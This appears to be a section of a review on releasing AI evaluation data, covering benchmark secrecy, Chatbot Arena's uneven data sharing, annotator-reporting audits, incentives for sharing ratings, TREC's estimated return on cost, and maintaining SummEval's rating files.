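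Truong and colleagues argue for keeping a test's questions and answers private but publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. Their example is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, and outside experts review the results. Secrecy has to be stricter for language models, because anyone who tests one through a company's service sends that company every question.

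Outsiders can't check a secret benchmark for errors, so they have to trust its owner to look for them and admit them. With a public benchmark, they can check for themselves. In SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, models fix software bugs. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, so models may have appeared weaker than they were. Anyone could check this finding against the public tasks.

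The owner may also have reasons not to look for errors. Truong and colleagues warn that a company could run a private test while selling access or advice to the developers it ranks, and could shape the test to suit its clients. Publishing the design reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a well-described test can still have badly written questions. A sensible compromise is to let a few outside experts inspect the items and answers under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find.

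### Who received Chatbot Arena's data

Some developers can also see test data that is hidden from the public. This can happen on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write the questions and companies can record the ones their models answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much data each company had received from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

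| Models | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The shares are based on how often each provider's models took part in comparisons. Two models answer each question, so two companies can receive the same question.

The site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Companies could also test unreleased versions, and Meta tested 27 in a single month. A developer that ran its own model could record every question sent to it, but developers whose models ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

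Singh and colleagues then tested how much training on Arena data improves a model's Arena performance. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing none, 30% or 70% of the ordinary training examples with Arena data. On 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the copies beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU didn't improve. Past questions also help because some are repeated, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

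In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. The two sides' figures are closer than this suggests, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the critics' estimate for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Two companies still received about 40% of the data between them, which LMArena said was because it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

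Their objection to the training experiment is stronger. The experiment used a fixed set of questions and an LLM judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain in the votes of real visitors. It does show that training on Arena data can improve a model's answers to Arena-style questions, which is enough to make unequal access a concern.

The operators promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), the company releases "a fraction of the data" and the code that computes the ranking. It also gives conversation data to developers that are testing unreleased models. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms. Arena has published the full history of its rankings, which shows how scores changed but contains no votes or conversations.

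*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes releasing all of Arena's data so that every developer can train on it. This is less harmful than publishing a fixed test, because Arena ranks models on new questions. It would remove much of large companies' advantage, although their models would still receive new questions first. Publishing the questions also depends on what visitors agreed to. Arena could release every vote immediately and the permitted conversations a few months later, after removing personal details and anything it still wants to use as a test.

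### What to open at each stage

Most of the danger comes from publishing items together with their answers, so a publisher can open other parts of an evaluation much earlier.

| Material | Before scoring | While the test is in use | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Keep closed, apart from samples that will never count | Keep closed, or publish without answers if a server does the scoring | Publish in an encrypted file |
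| Reference answers | Keep closed | Keep closed | Publish in an encrypted file |
| System outputs | None yet | Keep closed if they reveal items or answers | Publish with the items |
| Human ratings | None yet | Publish with codes in place of the texts | Publish with the texts |

Published system outputs can reveal test answers in ways that are easy to miss. On a multiple-choice test, a file that lists each model's chosen letter and whether it was correct gives away the answer key. Identifying items by code and listing only whether each model answered correctly avoids this, and still allows a paired comparison between two models.

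Human ratings published with only codes for the item, system and annotator reveal almost nothing about the test and still allow most kinds of reanalysis, though readers need the texts to find out why a system scored badly. Annotators' comments may quote the items, so they should stay private until the test is retired. Ratings that are themselves the test, as in WMT's shared task on automatic metrics, should stay private until the organisers have scored the metrics.

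A publisher should set a benchmark's retirement date before the first test, or the outputs may stay private for as long as the benchmark remains popular. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for openness partly on the grounds that undetected flaws in tests do more harm than contamination. That argument is strongest for tests that have already leaked, such as HumanEval, because restricting them now would make them harder to study without removing them from any model's training data.

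## Paying for, crediting and maintaining a release

A publisher who promises to open a test after retiring it has to keep the files until then and find someone to prepare them. Some researchers skip this work and offer to send their data on request. Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tested how well that works. They checked all 395 full papers from the 2011 and 2016 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and emailed the authors whenever a paper used data or code without a working link. The emails implied that the team was about to reproduce that paper, and one sender was a past ACL president, so authors had good reason to reply.

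| | 2011 papers | 2016 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data: working link in the paper | 64% | 79% |
| Data: authors supplied it on request | 18 of 55 (33%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Code: working link in the paper | 19% | 36% |
| Code: authors supplied it on request | 21 of 118 (18%) | 51 of 141 (36%) |

Authors most often replied that they couldn't share because they had changed jobs and lost access, had used a company's private tools, or no longer had the files. More than a dozen promised to send something and never did. Requests for data failed about as often for papers a year old as for papers six years old, so lost files explain only some of the failures.

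The study is eight years old, and most of the "data" were collections of text for training and testing systems. Wieling and colleagues did not count human ratings separately.

### What papers report about their annotators

Two audits from June 2026 cover human judgements directly. In the first, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long outputs such as summaries, stories and dialogues. They checked each paper for 20 details that readers need to interpret or repeat an evaluation, and expected 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

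Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities that annotators judged, and 85% gave the number of rated items. Only 29% mentioned pay, 11% mentioned an ethics review, and 9% reported a measure of statistical uncertainty. Mei and colleagues counted any mention, however vague, so these figures are generous. They are also somewhat uncertain because the people who coded the papers agreed only moderately on yes-or-no questions in a trial (Cohen's kappa 0.51).

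The second audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published since 2018. On 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model's answers matched the final answers about as well as two people's answers matched each other. Papers usually reported the annotators' recruitment method (90%) and expertise (87%), but seldom their language skills (24%) or training (19%).

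Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that, in every year they studied, researchers documented evaluations of models less well than the annotation of new datasets. The gap included recruitment, training, pay and quality control. Researchers probably describe annotation carefully in a dataset paper because it is their main product, while in a paper on a new system they treat the evaluation as one table among several, even though it often supports the paper's main claim.

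### How often researchers release the ratings

Both audits measure reporting rather than release. A team can describe its annotators thoroughly and keep every rating private, or publish the ratings and say little about who gave them. Kunilovskaya's team didn't count releases, and its nearest measure was the share of tasks with published guidelines, which was 34%.

The best direct count comes from *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), which surveyed 66 papers from 2021. Of the 48 papers with a human evaluation, one released the ratings. Two of 65 papers released their systems' outputs on the test set. Yet 82% of the papers with a human evaluation documented what they asked annotators to do, so a field can improve its reporting a great deal without releasing more ratings. The sample is small, but if the 48 papers were typical, the share of papers that release ratings in the wider literature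 is unlikely to be above about 11%.

Researchers release new datasets much more often than the ratings behind their own results. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 forms that authors filled in when submitting papers to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors claimed to link to a downloadable copy in 71% of submissions with new data. ReproHum's finding that only 13% of the human evaluations it examined were practical to repeat is consistent with authors rarely sharing their ratings.

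Neither 2026 audit repeated the count of released ratings. But both teams published their coded data, so someone could add a column for releases without starting again.

### Who pays and who gains

Kunilovskaya and colleagues put the staff cost of their hand-coded sample at about €6,300, or roughly €88 for each of the 72 tasks. The next team can download it for free, which is good for research as a whole but gives each team a reason to wait for another to pay. Suppose a set of ratings costs €10,000 to collect and is worth €8,000 to each of five laboratories. The ratings are worth €40,000 to the five together, but no laboratory would pay for them alone. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) give this as a reason for governments to fund shared test collections.

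Once a group has paid for ratings, releasing them costs little. The group may still withhold them because rivals could publish the next finding first or discover a mistake. Delaying the release for a fixed period addresses the first worry. It doesn't protect the group from having its mistakes found, and it shouldn't, because letting others find them is a main reason to release ratings.

Companies have a further reason to withhold ratings, since competitors could use them for free to train automatic metrics and chatbots. Apple, for example, keeps some of its translation ratings private. A company can reasonably protect a large collection of this kind, but withholding the few hundred ratings behind a public claim about its own product is much harder to justify, because nobody can check the claim without them.

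Human ratings are also becoming scarcer relative to demand. Mei and colleagues found that 66% of the papers on long generated texts at the 2023 ACL meeting included a human evaluation, but only 44% did in 2025. Half of the papers they read closely used LLM judges, and researchers need human ratings to validate those judges. This makes each released set more useful to outsiders, but it also makes private ratings more valuable to their owners.

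### Citations, dataset tracks and joint papers

Researchers are rewarded largely through reputation, so the obvious benefit of a release is more citations. Wieling and colleagues found that papers from 2016 with a link to their code had a median of 8 citations, against 6 for those without one. For 2011 the medians were 60 and 30, but the difference was not statistically significant. The link may not have caused the extra citations, since authors who plan their work carefully may both share more and write better papers. The comparison also concerns code, and a file of ratings may not attract as many readers.

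Reviewers offer little immediate reward for releasing code or data. Magnusson and colleagues found that a link to code raised reviewers' opinion of a paper's reproducibility by 0.30 on a five-point scale but hardly changed its chance of acceptance. Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than others, even though 86% of them described how they had collected it. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that reviewers value new models more than new data, though papers on datasets may also be harder to reproduce.

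Some conferences now have separate tracks for datasets, where reviewers treat the data as the contribution. These tracks help projects like SummEval, which collected ratings in order to publish them. A team whose ratings are a by-product of a paper on a new summariser gains little, because it would have to write a second paper to get credit for them.

Shared tasks offer better rewards for supplying ratings. The organisers can make everyone who contributes ratings a co-author of the joint report, and the teams also get a comparison with their competitors. In 2006, for example, WMT's competing teams rated translations without pay. But co-authorship rewards people only once, and gives nobody a reason to maintain the files five years later.

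### Whether checklists change behaviour

Conferences can also ask authors about their data when they submit a paper. The form that Magnusson and colleagues studied had up to 19 items, such as "A link to a downloadable version of the data", and authors had to mark each as true, false or not applicable. They did not have to include any of the items in the paper.

Magnusson and colleagues found signs that authors reported more about their experiments after the form appeared in 2020. But they relied on authors' own answers for the later papers, while other researchers had checked the earlier ones by hand, which makes the later papers look better. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of authors said they had supplied code, but the figure dropped to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked. Submissions whose authors answered yes to everything also had a lower acceptance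 rate than the general trend predicted, perhaps because some authors ticked every box without reading.

A second form, the Responsible NLP Checklist of 2022, prompts authors to consider data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored every annotation task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported, and compared the trend before and after the checklist was introduced. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, stepped up slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain. Scores levelled off at about the same time for papers on new datasets and papers on model evaluation, so the growing number of poorly documented model evaluations cannot fully explain the slowdown.

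That study has no comparison group, so the checklist may have prevented a worse slowdown, and a similar NeurIPS form may already have influenced authors in 2021. Still, a form whose answers nobody checks seems to do little beyond reminding people who already meant to comply. The 2020 form also had no statement about system outputs or individual human ratings, so authors could answer yes to every statement and keep both private.

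It would be more useful to ask authors for a link to the individual ratings, or their reason for withholding them. Opening a link would take reviewers less effort than checking a claim about procedure. Authors would need time to prepare the file. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that conferences accept code and appendices a week after the main deadline, which would also suit ratings.

### What TREC returned on its cost

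NIST commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the value of TREC's shared evaluation data from 1991 to 2009. NIST and its partners spent $29 million on TREC in those years, about $1.5 million a year (in 2009 dollars).

Rowe and colleagues first considered asking researchers how much money TREC had saved them. Interviews showed that many could not say, because without TREC they would have done different research. The team instead used contingent valuation, a method from environmental economics in which people put a price on something that nobody sells, such as clean air. The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to the respondent's organisation. If the respondent said yes, it offered a higher sum, and if no, a lower one, until the answer changed. The sum was

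(M + N × V × P) × X

where M is the yearly fee for joining an organisation like the Linguistic Data Consortium ($20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies), N is the number of search researchers whose work the respondent knows, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), P is a percentage that starts at 50%, and X is the number of years the organisation has used TREC.

For a university group with five researchers and ten years of use, the first question would be whether TREC had contributed at least (20,000 + 5 × 146,000 × P) × 10 dollars, with P set at 50%, or about $3.9 million. If the respondent said no, P would fall to 25% and the amount to about $2.0 million. The lowest amount would be $200,000, the price of ten years' membership, and respondents who rejected that could give their own figure.

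The survey drew 404 replies, of which Rowe and colleagues used the 93 from people at American organisations. They estimated that these organisations had gained $105 million. They then raised the total to $153 million by assuming that similar organisations had gained as much per dollar of research spending. After discounting later years at 7%, they calculated that each dollar spent had returned $3.35 by the first estimate and $5.07 by the second. NIST has since described the return as $3 to $5 for every dollar.

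These figures have several weaknesses, some of which Rowe and colleagues acknowledge:

- The first sum can influence the final answer. A researcher who has just considered $3.9 million may find $2 million modest.
- People who had benefited from TREC were more likely to answer a survey about it. The higher estimate also extends their enthusiasm to organisations that did not reply.
- The costs include participants' registration and travel but not the time they spent preparing their systems. Rowe and colleagues thought that some respondents had already subtracted it.
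- The comparison assumes that nobody else would have started a similar programme by 2009, although the interviews suggested that another government agency might eventually have done so.

The survey also asked researchers how much faster people could find things on the web in 2009 than in 1999, and how much of the improvement TREC had made possible. Rowe and colleagues used the average answers to calculate that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. Guesses about such large quantities are too weak to support that figure, and the team sensibly left it out when calculating the return.

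The lower estimate would fall below one dollar per dollar spent only if respondents had overvalued TREC more than threefold or the missing costs exceeded $37 million after discounting. TREC therefore probably repaid its cost, but the exact return is very uncertain.

The estimate covers TREC's workshops and papers as well as its data, though the data seem to have mattered most. Of those who had used the test collections, 85% called them very important to their research, compared with 55% for the workshops. Nearly half of all respondents had used the collections for tasks that TREC never studied. But later researchers can seldom reuse ratings of generated text the way they reuse relevance judgements, so a funder should expect a smaller return from a file of summary ratings.

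### What became of SummEval's files

A government institute has looked after TREC's data for more than thirty years. Most rating files depend on the people who made them for upkeep, and even popular ones can become hard to use. When Narayanan could not open SummEval's official download in August 2026, he compared the copies that others had posted.

| Copy | What a user gets |
|---|---|
| Official download | An error message without a login |
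| First copy | One average score per summary for each quality, with no individual ratings |
| Second copy | Individual ratings, but 1,700 summaries from 17 systems |
| Third copy | Individual ratings for 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, plus the full news articles |

Only the third copy has both the original's 16 systems and the individual ratings, so he used that one. Someone who chose the second copy would rank a system that was not in the original evaluation, and could get results that differ from the published ones without knowing why.

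Narayanan still had to check that the third copy was sound. He confirmed that every summary had three expert ratings and five crowd ratings, all whole numbers from 1 to 5. Then he recalculated the agreement among the crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha) and got an average of 0.496, close to the 0.492 in the original paper. For the experts, his values for coherence and relevance matched those of another research team.

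These checks would catch missing or invented ratings, but not every error. Alpha depends on how closely the ratings of each summary agree, so it stays the same if a whole set of eight ratings moves to the wrong summary. If someone had mixed up the systems within each article, the annotators would still agree, but their ratings would no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones. Neither Narayanan nor SummEval's creators report such a mix-up. But SummEval's crowd ratings show this pattern, so a user who wants to explain it should first check that the codes match the original records.

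In SummEval, the item code identifies the news article, so all 16 summaries of an article share it. A program that treats the code as unique will reduce 1,600 summaries to 100 without warning. Users can avoid this by combining the article code with the name of the summarization system, but it would be safer for the publisher to give each summary its own code.

### Keeping a release usable

A publisher can prevent most of these problems in an afternoon. The first step is to put the files in a permanent archive instead of on a personal website or a company's storage account. Archives such as Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs, give each deposit a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference that still leads to the right page if the address changes. Other researchers can also cite the DOI, which helps the people who collected the ratings get credit.

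The second step is to number the versions and record every change. Suppose the group with the two summarisers discovers after publication that annotator 1 swapped the scores of the two summaries of article 3. The group corrects the scores and later removes a comment in which an annotator named her employer.

| Version | Change | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | 3.58 | 3.33 |
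| 1.1 | Corrected annotator 1's swapped ratings of article 3 | 3.75 | 3.17 |
| 1.2 | Deleted one comment, ratings unchanged | 3.75 | 3.17 |

A's lead is 0.25 in version 1.0 and 0.58 in version 1.1. Without version numbers, two teams who downloaded the file in different months would get different results and might blame each other's code. The group should keep version 1.0 available so that people can check papers that used it. Once the group has found the comment, however, it should withdraw both versions because they expose the annotator. It can replace them with copies that lack the comment and explain the replacement in the log.

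The third step is to publish a checksum for each version. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anything in the file does. With one, Narayanan could have confirmed in seconds that a copy was identical to the original. A checksum wouldn't have helped with a copy converted to another format, because conversion changes the checksum even if every rating stays the same. A publisher should therefore also state a few simple totals. For SummEval these would be 1,600 summaries, 16 systems, eight annotators per summary and 51,200 ratings. With those totals, Narayanan could have seen at once that the copy with 17 systems didn't match the original.

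The release needs a named maintainer and a way to report errors. Users who find mistakes seldom fix them for others. In the survey of 2021 papers, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found 13 that could have corrected problems in a dataset, three of which released an updated version. Only one of 59 papers added to a dataset's documentation.

The maintainer has to answer messages, decide which corrections to accept, and post new versions. This takes little time in most years, but a student who leaves for a company may lose access to the files, as had happened to some authors whom Wieling and colleagues contacted. A permanent staff member is a safer choice, with a second person who also has the passwords. If neither can continue, they should say so on the download page and let someone else take over. Even without a maintainer, a file is still useful as long as people can download it and know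 which version they have.
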